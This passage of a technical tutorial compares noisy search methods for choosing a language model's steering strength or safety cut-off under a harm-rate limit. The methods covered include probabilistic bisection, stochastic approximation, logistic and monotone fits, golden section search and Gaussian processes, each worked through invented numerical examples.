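| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 passes (false) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 fails | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 fails | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.6 |

The final weights add up to 128, and the running total reaches half of that, 64, at 0.6. The two results at 0.5 have cancelled out, leaving only the evidence from 0.3. The developer has five evaluations left and is about to test the right setting.

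On a short list of settings, though, always testing the median can leave the search stuck. Suppose 0.5 fails, 0.7 passes, and 0.6 then fails by bad luck. The weights are now 1 for each setting up to 0.5, 4 for 0.6, 16 for 0.7 and 4 for each setting above. The median is 0.7, so the developer tests 0.7 again, and it passes. Further passes at 0.7 only reduce the weight of the settings above it, so the median stays at 0.7 and the developer never returns to 0.6. About 23% of searches in the shared example end this way.

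*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) uses a rule that avoids the trap. If 0.7 is the answer, the curve crosses the limit between 0.6 and 0.7, so a test at either one is informative. After the first repeated pass at 0.7, the weights total 29, so the halfway point is 14.5. The weights up to 0.6 add up to 10, and including the weight of 0.7 brings the sum to 26. The halfway point is closer to 10 than to 26, so the developer tests 0.6.

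The next table shows how often each method ends at each setting in the shared example. The figures follow from the probability that each setting passes with 200 prompts (400 in the second row).

| Method | 0.5 or lower | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection, one evaluation per test | 17% | 57% | 23% | 4% |
| Bisection, two evaluations per test | 7% | 67% | 25% | 1% |
| Eight evaluations, always at the median | 4% | 58% | 33% | 4% |
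| Eight evaluations, at the nearer end | 8% | 76% | 15% | 1% |

Results in the first column break the limit. The weights with the nearer-end rule find the right setting most often, but they break the limit at least as often as bisection with two evaluations per test. A developer who cares mainly about staying within the limit would gain more from a stricter pass mark, which a later section covers.

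### Reliability near the crossing

Multiplying by 4 every time assumes that results are equally reliable at every setting. In the example, an evaluation is correct 99.8% of the time at 0.4, 83% at 0.5, 71% at 0.6 and 96% at 0.7. With a finer list of settings, reliability would fall further, because a setting just above the crossing has almost the same harm rate as one just below it. Frazier and colleagues point out that the probability of a correct result approaches one half as the tested setting approaches the crossing, and the median rule leads the search to these settings.

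Overestimating the reliability of results produces false confidence. Suppose results at some setting are right only 55% of the time, and three in a row agree. Updating by a factor of 4 per result, which assumes 80% reliability, shifts the weights by 64 to 1, when the evidence justifies only 1.8 to 1.

Frazier and colleagues solve this by repeating the evaluation at each setting until the verdict is reliable. The developer keeps a running score, adding 1 for every result that points up and subtracting 1 for every result that points down. After m results, the developer stops if the score is at least this far from zero:

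√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

The sign of the score is then the verdict, which is wrong with probability at most γ/2. The developer chooses γ, so this bound is known and the weights can again be updated by a fixed factor. The test always ends unless the setting is exactly at the crossing.

With this change, Frazier and colleagues prove that the distance between the median and the true crossing shrinks geometrically with the number of settings tested. But each setting takes more evaluations as the search nears the crossing. As the total number of evaluations T grows, the error shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many evaluations.

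Eight evaluations are too few for this remedy. For verdicts that are right at least 80% of the time, γ is 0.4, and the score can reach the boundary after six results only if they all agree. The developer would therefore use at least six of the eight evaluations on the first setting, and six correct results in a row at 0.5 happen only one time in three. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, also found that the method performs poorly on small budgets.

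They instead run a fixed number of repetitions at each setting, estimate the reliability from how well the results agree, and use that estimate to update the weights. The estimate is too high near the crossing because the majority always makes up at least half the results. For five tosses of a fair coin, the majority's average share is 69%. Rodriguez and Ludkovski found that drawing the next setting at random in proportion to the weights helps, since always testing the median lets such errors build up.

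A developer who counts harmful replies can estimate reliability without repetitions. For normally distributed noise, Rodriguez and Ludkovski give the probability of a correct direction as Φ(gap/standard error), where the gap is the distance between the true rate and the limit, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The developer can use the measured rate in place of the true one. A measured rate of 7% is 1.1 standard errors above the limit, so its reliability is about 87% and the factor is 6.5. A rate of 4.5% gives 63% and a factor of 1.7. A count of exactly 10 harmful replies gives 50%, so the weights don't change. About two in five false passes at t = 0.5 come from such a count.

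### How many replies a search needs

Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, studied the same problem with coins. The searcher has n coins, ordered by their probability of landing heads, but doesn't know the probabilities. The searcher must find two neighbouring coins whose probabilities lie on either side of a target, or come within ε of it. In the shared example, each setting is a coin, each judged reply is a toss, and the limit is the target. One of Karp and Kleinberg's own examples is a college choosing among increasingly lenient admission thresholds to reach a desired admission rate, which is close to choosing a cut-off for a filter.

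Plain bisection with repeated tosses needs on the order of log n × log log n / ε² tosses. It makes about log n comparisons, and each must be reliable enough that all of them are likely to be correct, which adds the factor log log n. Karp and Kleinberg found two methods that remove this factor. The first gives each coin a weight and adjusts the weights after every toss, as in probabilistic bisection. The second is bisection with backtracking, which returns to an earlier comparison when later results suggest an error. Karp and Kleinberg also proved that no method can improve on log n / ε² by more than a constant factor.

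The constants matter more than the factor. Gretta and Price estimate that even the better of these two methods beats plain repetition only when n is above 10 to the power of 10¹¹. In their simulations with a thousand coins, the backtracking method needed more than 2.9 million tosses, while the others needed fewer than 6,000. Their own method starts with weights and then checks a shortlist of the settings it visited most. It beat repeated bisection only above about a thousand coins, and with a billion coins, repeated bisection needed 2.3 times as many tosses. A developer with eleven settings therefore has little reason to use anything elaborate. The advantage of the weights in the table above comes from one invented curve, and repeated bisection is easier to implement correctly.

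For a large number of settings, Gretta and Price prove that the best possible method needs roughly

2α(1 − α) ln n / ε²

tosses, where α is the target. Each toss gives only a small amount of information about which of the n answers is right, and the formula divides the total information needed by the amount per toss. With a limit of 5%, eleven settings and ε at two percentage points, it gives about 570 replies. For one percentage point it gives about 2,280, which is more than the developer's 1,600. The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter for a list this short, so both figures are rough. Still, they suggest that the developer can expect to get within two points of the limit, but not within one.

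Because of the factor α(1 − α), a low limit requires fewer replies than a limit near 50%, provided the method makes use of this. Karp and Kleinberg's methods lose this advantage because they add random tosses to convert every problem to a target of one half. For a limit of 5%, the developer would count each harmless reply as harmful with probability 47%, so that a setting with a true rate of 5% comes out at 50%. The added randomness means the developer needs about 19 times as many replies.

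### Stepping towards the limit

Bisection uses only the direction of each result. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, introduced a search in which the size of the gap matters as well. For a falling harm rate, the update is

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + aₙ × (yₙ − α)

where yₙ is the rate measured at setting tₙ and aₙ is a step size that shrinks as the search goes on. A common choice is aₙ = a/n for some constant a. If the measured rate is far above the limit, the setting rises a lot, and if it is just below, the setting falls slightly. The shrinking steps average out the noise. Robbins and Monro showed that if the curve is monotone, tₙ tends to the crossing.

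Suppose the developer starts at t = 0.3 with a = 4, and 32 of 200 replies (16%) are harmful. The next setting is 0.3 + 4 × (0.16 − 0.05) = 0.74, where the true rate is about 2.6%. The step size is now 4/2 = 2, so if the second evaluation measures that rate exactly, the setting falls to 0.74 − 2 × 0.024 = 0.69.

If every evaluation returned the true rate, the search would be at 0.62 after eight evaluations. The true crossing is at 0.58 if the curve runs straight between the listed settings. With a = 1, the search would reach only 0.48, where the harm rate is still 7.7%. The best value of a in this example is 4, which is one divided by the steepness of the curve at the crossing. With a = 1, the error eventually shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many evaluations. A value that is too large increases the error much less. With a = 16, the error from noise is about 1.5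 times as large as with a = 4, although the first step would overshoot the range and the developer would have to stop it at 1.0.

Frazier and colleagues list this need for tuning as a drawback of stochastic approximation. With a well-chosen step size, its error shrinks as 1/√T, slightly faster than the rate they prove for probabilistic bisection. That difference is too small to matter with eight evaluations, and a good step size depends on the steepness of the curve, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Stochastic approximation also returns only one setting, while the weights in probabilistic bisection show which other settings are still plausible.

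### Fitting a curve to all the results

A developer can also spread the evaluations over the range, fit a falling curve to all the results, and find where it crosses the limit. The table shows one set of invented results. The counts are close to their expected values except at 0.5, where 10 replies are harmful instead of 14.

| Setting t | Harmful replies out of 200 | Monotone fit (%) | Logistic fit (%) |
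|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 16.5 | 15.3 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A monotone fit is the falling curve closest to the measured rates. Wherever a rate rises from one setting to the next, the fit replaces both rates with their average, repeating until no rises remain. The rates in the table already fall throughout, so the fit changes nothing and the developer accepts 0.5. If 12 replies had been harmful at 0.6, the fit would have averaged them with the 10 at 0.5 to get 5.5% at both settings, and the developer would have chosen 0.7. The fit corrects a rate only when that rate is out of order with its neighbours. With these eight settings, it wrongly accepts 0.5 about 13% of the time, compared with 17% for a single evaluation.

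A logistic fit assumes more about the shape. It assumes that the log-odds of a harmful reply follow a straight line:

ln(h/(1 − h)) = b₀ + b₁t

In the table, the best fit has b₀ = −0.35 and b₁ = −4.53. The fitted rate at 0.5 is 6.8%, because the results at the other seven settings outweigh the lucky result at 0.5. The curve crosses 5% at 0.57, so the developer chooses 0.6. With these eight settings, the estimated crossing has a standard error of about 0.03. By a rough calculation, the developer would choose 0.6 about 66% of the time, 0.7 about 34% of the time, and 0.5 less than 1% of the time.

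This is the lowest risk of breaking the limit among the methods compared here, but the invented curve is nearly logistic. Suppose instead that the true rate stayed at 7% from 0.5 to 0.7 and dropped to 2% at 0.8 and 1% at 0.9. The fitted curve would cross the limit at about 0.65, and the developer would choose 0.7, where the true rate is still above the limit. More prompts at the same settings wouldn't help. The developer can guard against this by running the last one or two evaluations at the chosen setting and comparing the measured rate with the fitted one.

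Fitting can also be combined with probabilistic bisection. In *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018), Rodriguez and Ludkovski fit a flexible version of the logistic curve to all the counts so far and use it to estimate how reliable a result would be at every setting, including untested ones. They use these estimates to set the factors for the weights. They don't rely on the fitted curve alone because uncertainty about a curve's height is hard to convert into uncertainty about where it crosses a limit, and because a flexible curve doesn't use the knowledge that there is only one crossing. In simulations, the combined method had smaller errors than their earlier one, and its intervals contained the true crossing much more often. Their tests used artificial curves and a problem in option pricing, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would suit language models.

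### Dose-finding and staircases

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A cancer trial may test a handful of fixed doses on a few dozen patients to find the dose at which, say, a quarter of patients suffer serious side effects. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) describes dose-finding as the kind of problem Robbins and Monro set out to solve, but notes that researchers have seldom used their method in actual trials.

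Statisticians have instead developed methods that fit a curve. In the continual reassessment method, they guess the harm rate at each dose before the trial and then adjust all the guesses with a single number. One common version raises every guess to the same power. After each patient or small group, they re-estimate the power and give the next patients the dose whose predicted rate is closest to the target. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010) reviews this method and related ones.

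A developer could use this method in the same way. Suppose the initial guesses are 10% at t = 0.5 and 6% at t = 0.6, and the first evaluation measures 7% at 0.5. The power that turns 10% into 7% is ln 0.07 / ln 0.10 = 1.15. Raising the 6% guess to that power gives 3.9%, so 0.6 is the next setting to test. The full method also puts a prior distribution on the power, so the first result would change it less. Because there is only one number to estimate, a developer can learn a lot from a few evaluations, but the guesses fix the shape of the curve, and the search can settle on the wrong setting if that shape is wrong.

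Clinical trials usually start at a low dose and increase it, because an overdose harms a patient. An offline test of a language model carries no such risk, so the developer can start in the middle of the range.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they look for the faintest sound or light a person can detect. One of their methods, QUEST, assumes a curve of known steepness and keeps a weight on each possible position of that curve, much like probabilistic bisection. Each new trial uses the sound or light level most likely to be the threshold, given the results so far.

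The older staircase method uses no curve. It moves the setting up or down one step at a time after short runs of responses. For a 5% limit, the developer could raise t by one step after any harmful reply and lower it by one step after 14 harmless replies in a row. Steps up and down balance when (1 − h)¹⁴ = 1/2, or h = 4.8%. The setting then fluctuates around that point, and the developer averages the settings visited. This method suits steering strength, which the developer can change between replies, but not a penalty weight in training.

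### If the curve turns back

All of these methods assume that the curve is monotone, and all except the logistic fit also assume that its direction is known. The earlier steering example violates the first assumption because the refusal rate rises and then collapses, and only strengths 0.2 and 0.3 meet the 90% target. The table assumes that every evaluation returns the true rate. The two curve fits use the four strengths from the earlier check (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0).

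| Method | What it assumes | What it normally returns | Result in the steering example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Monotone curve, correct verdicts | One setting | No strength works |
| Probabilistic bisection | Monotone curve, known reliability | A weight for every setting | Most weight on 1.0 |
| Stochastic approximation | Monotone curve, suitable step size | One setting | 0.17 or 1.0, depending on the step size |
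| Monotone fit | Monotone curve | A rate for every tested setting | 45% refusal at every strength |
| Logistic fit | Log-odds on a straight line | A whole curve and its crossing | Refusal falls from 83% to 8% |

Probabilistic bisection tests 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each failure shifts probability toward higher settings. After these three failures, more than half the probability is on 1.0, where the model refuses almost nothing. The developer should add a candidate for "no setting works", because otherwise the search has no other candidate to move probability to if 1.0 also fails.

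Stochastic approximation can find the right region if it starts at 0 and takes small steps. With a = 0.5, the first step goes to 0.15, and after eight evaluations the search is at 0.17, just short of the strengths that work. With a = 2, the first step goes to 0.6, past the peak. Because the refusal rate there is low, the next step raises the strength further, to the top of the range.

The fitted curves are also wrong, but the developer can see this by comparing them with the measurements. At strength 0.3, the measured refusal rate is 94%, while the monotone fit gives 45% and the logistic fit gives 59%. With 50 prompts per strength, these gaps are about seven and five standard errors. Fitting a curve is therefore worthwhile after any search, even bisection, as long as the tested settings fall on both sides of the bend. In this example, bisection tests nothing below 0.5 and the refusal rates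 it collects only fall, but the developer can still notice that they fall where they should rise, and test a weaker setting.

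## Finding the best setting on a curve with one peak

A single combined score doesn't show whether to raise or lower the setting, although one accurate evaluation is enough to show this in a search for a limit. In the shared example, a score of about 63 could mean that t is near 0.4 and should rise, or near 0.8 and should fall, so the developer has to compare at least two settings to find out.

According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), most current research chooses steering strengths by grid search, which tests every setting on a list and takes a lot of compute. The paper's method, SteerBoost, generates only the start of a reply at each candidate strength, uses it to predict which strengths will work, and generates full replies only for those. If the curve has a single peak, the developer can skip much of the list without a predictor.

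### Golden section search

Suppose the developer tests 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.6 scores higher. If the peak were at 0.4 or below, the curve would fall from 0.4 onward, and 0.6 would have scored lower. The peak must therefore be above 0.4, so the developer can discard 0.4 and everything below it. If 0.4 had scored higher, the same argument would have ruled out 0.6 and everything above it.

Golden section search, which Kiefer published in 1953, places the two interior settings so that the developer can reuse one of them. On a range from 0 to 1, they are at 0.382 and 0.618. If the developer discards everything below 0.382, the remaining range is 0.618 long, and the old setting at 0.618 is 0.236 above its lower end. That is 38.2% of the new length, exactly where the lower interior setting should be, so the developer needs only one new evaluation, at 0.764. This works because the share of the range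 kept each time, ρ, satisfies ρ² = 1 − ρ, which gives ρ = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) uses this search to tune an image generator's guidance weight, which controls how closely the images follow the prompt. It gives the number of evaluations as 2 + log(range/tolerance)/log 1.618, rounded up, so 12 evaluations narrow a range to a hundredth of its length.

Testing the two ends as well sometimes lets the developer discard more of the range. As *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) explains for learning rates, if the lower end scores best of the four settings, the peak can't be above the lower interior setting.

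*Tuning Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers via Greedy Incremental Divergence Minimization* (2025) proves that, with exact scores, the search finds a local optimum even on a curve with several peaks if it starts from three settings of which the middle one is at least as good as the outer two. In the earlier steering example, the strengths 0, 0.3 and 0.6 meet this condition, with refusal rates of 60%, 94% and 25%. However, the search could still miss a higher peak.

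### The search on noisy scores

The table follows the search on S in the shared example. Settings are rounded to the nearest tenth, and each gets one evaluation of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The chance of error is the probability that the worse setting gets the higher score. It equals Φ(−gap/standard error), using the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

| Comparison | True scores | Standard error of the difference | Chance of error | Settings left if correct |
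|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 with 0.6 | 62 and 73.5 | 8.5 | 9% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 0.6 with 0.8 | 73.5 and 64 | 6.7 | 8% | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 with 0.6 | 71 and 73.5 | 7.6 | 37% | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 0.6 with 0.7 | 73.5 and 71 | 6.8 | 36% | 0.6 |

The noise is about the same in every row, but the gap shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.5 as the settings move closer together, so comparisons between the closest settings are the least reliable. The search ends at 0.6 about 46% of the time and at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 more than 90% of the time, so the chosen setting is usually at most 2.5 points below the best.

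When the search reuses a setting's score, it also reuses the error in that score. It uses the score at 0.6 in all four comparisons. The search ends at 0.6 only 7% of the time if that score is one standard error too low, at 68.5, and 85% of the time if it is one standard error too high. The developer could use the three remaining evaluations to repeat 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but this lowers the chance of error in comparing 0.5 with 0.6 only from 37% to 32%.

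The developer would need about 7,400 harmful and 7,400 harmless prompts at each setting for the difference between 71 and 73.5 to equal two standard errors. Using the same prompts at both settings reduces the number needed. Suppose 3.5% of harmful prompts succeed only at 0.5 and 1% only at 0.6, as before, and the model refuses 6% of harmless prompts only at 0.6 and 1% only at 0.5. The developer would then need about 3,000 of each kind, still far more than they have.

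### Repeating each comparison

Testing both settings until their confidence intervals no longer overlap can go on forever. In the example, 0.5 and 0.7 both have a true score of 71, so no number of prompts will show which is better. The developer doesn't need to know, because the peak lies between the two settings and they can safely discard either end.

Stochastic golden search uses this fact. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a version that fixes the number of repetitions in advance. It assumes that the developer knows a minimum slope C: two settings on the same side of the peak, a distance d apart, differ in score by at least C × d. If both interior settings are on the same side, the difference is large enough to detect. If the peak is between them, either decision is safe. In stage s, the developer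 samples both ends and both interior settings

(2/ε²) × ln(6n) times each, with ε = C/1.618^(s+3)

where n is the total number of samples and scores lie between 0 and 1.

If the curve also has a maximum slope, the regret, which is the total shortfall in score over all n samples, grows no faster than √n × log n. The average shortfall per sample therefore shrinks roughly as log n/√n. The stated condition doesn't require a minimum slope close to the peak, but the proof does, because all the comparisons are close to the peak once the search has narrowed. The guarantee therefore covers pointed peaks but not rounded ones, where the slope falls to zero.

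The guarantee also requires too many evaluations here. One harmful and one harmless prompt together give an S of 100, 0, −200 or −300, so S spans 400 points. The smallest slope in the example is 2.5 points per 0.1, so C is 0.0625 after rescaling. The first stage would need more than 200,000 such pairs of prompts at each of the four settings.

### A third interior setting

Combes and Proutière (2015), in *Unimodal Bandits without Smoothness*, prove that golden section search can't be made reliable for all single-peaked curves without an assumption such as a minimum slope. Any test that samples only the ends and two interior settings, and has less than a 25% risk of discarding the peak, will fail to reach a decision at least half the time on some curves, however many samples it takes. This happens, for example, when the two interior settings tie, because an almost identical curve could peak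 just outside either one.

Their solution is to test three settings, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the range. The developer samples all three equally until the middle one clearly scores higher than one of the others. If it beats the lower one, the developer discards the bottom quarter of the range, and if it beats the upper one, the top quarter. The middle setting can tie with a neighbour only if the peak lies between them. Since the peak can't be on both sides of the middle, the true scores must differ in at least one of the two comparisons.

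Combes and Proutière assume that the score falls away from the peak roughly in proportion to some power of the distance. This covers pointed and rounded peaks, and the developer doesn't need to know the power. After T samples, the error in the score is of order √(log T/T). In their simulations, the search spent longer on each range when the peak was flatter, and the runs they plot use a million samples. Eight evaluations allow at most two stages. Each stage keeps three quarters of the range and the new quarter points don't coincide with the old ones, so two stages use six evaluations and leave 56% of the range.

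The same layout works for concave curves. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) analyses it for the equivalent problem of finding the lowest point of a convex curve. With exact scores, two interior settings that divide the range into three blocks are enough, and each comparison removes a third of the range. With noisy scores, three blocks may not be enough to locate the peak. Suppose the settings 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 score 60, 70, 70 and 60. A concave curve through these scores could be flat at 70 in the middle or rise to 75 at 0.5. If the scores at 1/3 and 2/3 differ very slightly, the peak could also be in an outer block. Testing more prompts at the same settings would do little to distinguish these cases, and every sample might score at least five points below the peak.

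A fourth block puts a test in the middle. Lattimore proves that if the three interior settings fall short of the peak by Δ on average, the middle one scores at least Δ/2 higher than one of its neighbours. The developer can use this result to decide when to stop. If neither neighbour is more than three points below the middle setting, the three are on average within six points of the peak.

For concave curves with a known maximum slope, Lattimore shows that the regret is at most of order √n × log n when the allowed risk of failure is 1/n. The average of all tested settings then has an expected error of order log n/√n. A more elaborate method by Cheshire and colleagues achieves an error of order √(log log n/n), the best possible.

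A stage takes at most 3 + (96/Δ²) × ln(n/δ) samples, where δ is the allowed risk of error. For the first stage in the example, with S divided by 100, n = 1,600 and δ = 5%, the limit is about 52,000 pairs of prompts. S is also noisier than the proof allows. Yet one ordinary evaluation at each of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 puts the lower two about three standard errors apart. In practice, Lattimore recommends standard statistical tests, which need far fewer samples but lose the guarantee in extreme cases.

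### A probability for every possible peak

Luo and Powell (2023), in *Entropy Minimization for Optimization of Expensive, Unimodal Functions*, keep a probability for each possible location of the peak, update it after every comparison, and never discard a setting. Probabilistic bisection works in much the same way to find a crossing.

Suppose 0.6 scores higher than 0.4, and such a comparison is right 91% of the time. The developer multiplies the probability that the peak is at each setting by 0.91 for settings of 0.6 and above, and by 0.09 for settings of 0.4 and below. If the peak is at 0.5, either result is possible, so a simple choice is to multiply that probability by one half. The developer then divides each probability by the total so that they add up to 1 again. The table shows the results when 0.6 scores higher in each of the first three comparisons of the golden section search.

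| Result | Each of 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Each of 0.8 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.6 scores higher than 0.4 | 2% | 9% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.6 scores higher than 0.8 | 3% | 19% | 35% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.6 scores higher than 0.5 | 2% | 13% | 41% | 22% | 4% |

The third comparison changes little because it is right only 63% of the time. Luo and Powell would choose a different comparison. They calculate how much each possible new evaluation, paired with an earlier score, would reduce the entropy on average. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are and is zero when one setting has all the probability. After the second comparison, testing 0.5 against the old score at 0.6 would reduce the entropy by 0.05 bits, while testing 0.4 again would reduce it by 0.35 bits. By this measure, rechecking a coarse result is more useful than making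 a fine comparison. But the update treats comparisons that share a score as independent, so if 0.6 got a lucky score, the method would count that luck as evidence several times.

To estimate how reliable each comparison is, Luo and Powell use a finite list of candidate curves. They assume the list contains the true curve and the noise is normally distributed and equally large at every setting. Their theorem covers only the next step, where the information gained falls short of the best possible by at most four times the probability still on wrong curves. Since one comparison can yield at most one bit, this bound is uninformative until the true curve has a probability above 75%. They do not prove how fast the search approaches the peak.

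Their simulations used 30 evaluations. With medium noise, which they define as 3% to 12.5% of the curve's height (S has about 8% near its peak), the method was clearly the most accurate when the list contained the true curve. Its accuracy depends heavily on the list, though. On a test curve outside the lists, again with medium noise, the typical error was about 23 times as large with a list of lopsided gamma curves as with a list of quadratic curves. With the gamma list, the method did about 12 times worse than the best Gaussian-process method, a kind of search explained in the next section.

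### When the top is flat

A flat peak is hard to locate with any of these methods, but the developer may not need its exact location. Near a rounded peak, the score falls roughly with the square of the distance. If the peak is at 0.6 and a setting of 0.5 scores 2.5 points lower, then 0.55 scores only about 0.6 points lower. Detecting the smaller loss would take sixteen times as many prompts, or nearly 120,000 of each kind, so a developer who cares only about S should stop long before that.

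Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, where developers must divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Using published data for Llama 3, they found that a common method recommends about 60% too much data. This large error in the setting wastes only 6.5% of the budget, though that is still an estimated $1.4 million.

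The score can also stay flat while its parts change a lot. The settings 0.5 and 0.7 have the same S, but only 0.7 meets the 5% limit. The replies the developer already has give some evidence of this difference, because with 200 harmful prompts at each setting, the two harm rates differ by 1.8 standard errors on average. So when several settings have similar scores, the developer should compare h and r separately before choosing.

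*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) searched over the steering strength and the layer of the model at which to steer. For some concepts, even a coarse search quickly found a setting that worked well, while for others the peak was so narrow that small changes to the setting made steering work much less well.

### Fitting a parabola

Golden section search uses each score only to decide which of two settings is better. The developer could instead spread all eight evaluations over the range from 0.2 to 0.9, fit a parabola S = a + bt + ct² to the scores, and take its highest point, t = −b/(2c). A parabola fitted to the true scores peaks at 0.61. With one noisy evaluation at each setting, the estimated peak has a standard error of about 0.02, so by a rough calculation the developer chooses 0.6 about 97% of the time. The estimate is this accurate because scores far from the peak also help to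 locate it, and their differences are large compared with the noise.

It also does well because S happens to be close to a parabola. A different control might give scores that rise slowly and then collapse.

| Setting | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 70 | 45 | 20 |

The parabola peaks at 0.53 even without noise, so the developer chooses 0.5, where the score is 12 points lower than at 0.7. As with the curves fitted to find a crossing, more prompts don't help, but comparing the parabola with the measurements reveals the problem. At 0.7 the fitted score is 56 and the true score is 70.

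Czech and colleagues measured the same error in the method that recommended too much training data. That method fits a parabola to the model's loss at different sizes. On noise-free artificial data, the parabola finds the best size if the curve is symmetric. With the slightly lopsided curve from the study that introduced the method, the estimate is off by 0.3% if the tested sizes range from half to twice the best size, and by 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size.

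A quadratic can fit a symmetric curve badly if the curve's sides flatten out. In Luo and Powell's simulations, the response surface method, which usually means fitting a quadratic, did worst of all the methods at low and medium noise on three test curves, including a symmetric bell curve. A bell curve is almost flat far from its peak, and a parabola can't fit that flat part.

Fitting a parabola only to the settings near the highest score reduces the error caused by the curve's shape. In the lopsided example, a parabola through 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 peaks at 0.67, which rounds to the right setting. But a narrow fit is much more sensitive to noise. In the shared example, a parabola through single evaluations at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 curves upwards about a third of the time, so it has no peak.

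Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the known formula for the loss instead of a parabola. A developer tuning S can do something similar by fitting one logistic curve to the harm counts and another to the over-refusal counts, then calculating S from the two. In the shared example, this puts the peak very close to 0.6. The harm curve also estimates the harm rate at every setting near the peak, so the developer can check those settings against the 5% limit.

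## Searching a smooth curve whose shape is unknown

Fitting a logistic curve or a parabola works only if the true curve has roughly that shape, which the developer may not know in advance. A Gaussian process assumes less about the curve, mainly that nearby settings have similar scores. Bayesian optimization, a search method that usually uses a Gaussian process, is common in engineering. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used it to tune controllers on real hardware.

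### Predicting untested settings

A Gaussian process treats the unknown true scores at all settings as normally distributed and correlated with each other. Before the first evaluation, the developer chooses a prior mean m, a prior standard deviation s for how far scores typically lie from m, and a rule for how the correlation fades with distance. A common choice for the covariance between the scores at settings t and t′ is

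k(t, t′) = s² × exp(−(t − t′)²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale. Scores one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and scores three length scales apart have almost none.

Suppose the developer measures a score y₁ at setting t₁, with a known error variance σ². The true score at any setting t then has the following mean and variance:

μ(t) = m + (y₁ − m) × k(t, t₁)/(s² + σ²)

v(t) = s² − k(t, t₁)²/(s² + σ²)

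The measurement moves the prediction most at t₁ itself and hardly at all far away. A noisier measurement moves it less everywhere.

With several evaluations, the formulas become

μ(t) = m + kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − m)

v(t) = s² − kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k

Here k lists the covariances between t and each tested setting, K contains the covariances among the tested settings, and N has the error variances on its diagonal. *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) gives each setting its own error variance. This suits scores based on counts, because their standard error changes with the rate. In the shared example, the standard error of S is 6.8 points at t = 0.4 and 4.4 at t = 0.8.

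To work a case by hand, take a standard error of 5 for both settings, with m = 50, s = 20 and ℓ = 0.3. The developer measures 62 at t = 0.4 and 64 at t = 0.8, and wants to predict the score at 0.6. The covariance between 0.6 and each tested setting is 320, and the covariance between the two tested settings is 164. Since 0.6 is halfway between them, both measurements get the same weight, 320/(400 + 25 + 164) = 0.543. The prediction is

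μ(0.6) = 50 + 0.543 × (12 + 14) = 64.1

v(0.6) = 400 − 2 × 0.543 × 320 = 52

The standard deviation has dropped from 20 to 7.2. The true score, 73.5, is 1.3 standard deviations above the prediction. At t = 0, far from both measurements, the prediction is 53 with a standard deviation of 18, so the developer has learned very little about that end of the range.

### The length scale

The prediction depends heavily on ℓ. The table repeats the calculation for 0.6 with three length scales.

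| Length scale ℓ | Predicted score at 0.6 | Standard deviation | Distance of the true score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.3 | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 64.1 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 62.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

If the length scale is too short, the model's predictions use almost no information from neighbouring settings. If it is too long, its predictions are wrong but have low uncertainty. According to *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024), a length scale that is too short leads to too much exploration, and one that is too long leads to too little.

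Developers usually choose ℓ by maximum likelihood, taking the value that makes the observed scores most probable. In the example, this would select the flattest possible curve and miss the peak between the two settings. The two measured scores are close together, as they would be on a nearly flat curve, so their likelihood is twice as high with ℓ = 1 as with ℓ = 0.3 and keeps rising as ℓ grows. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) gives a similar one-dimensional example, in which a search with a fitted length scale keeps returning to a poor setting at 1 and never finds the peak at 0.3. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, warn that people often wrongly assume Gaussian processes are immune to overfitting.

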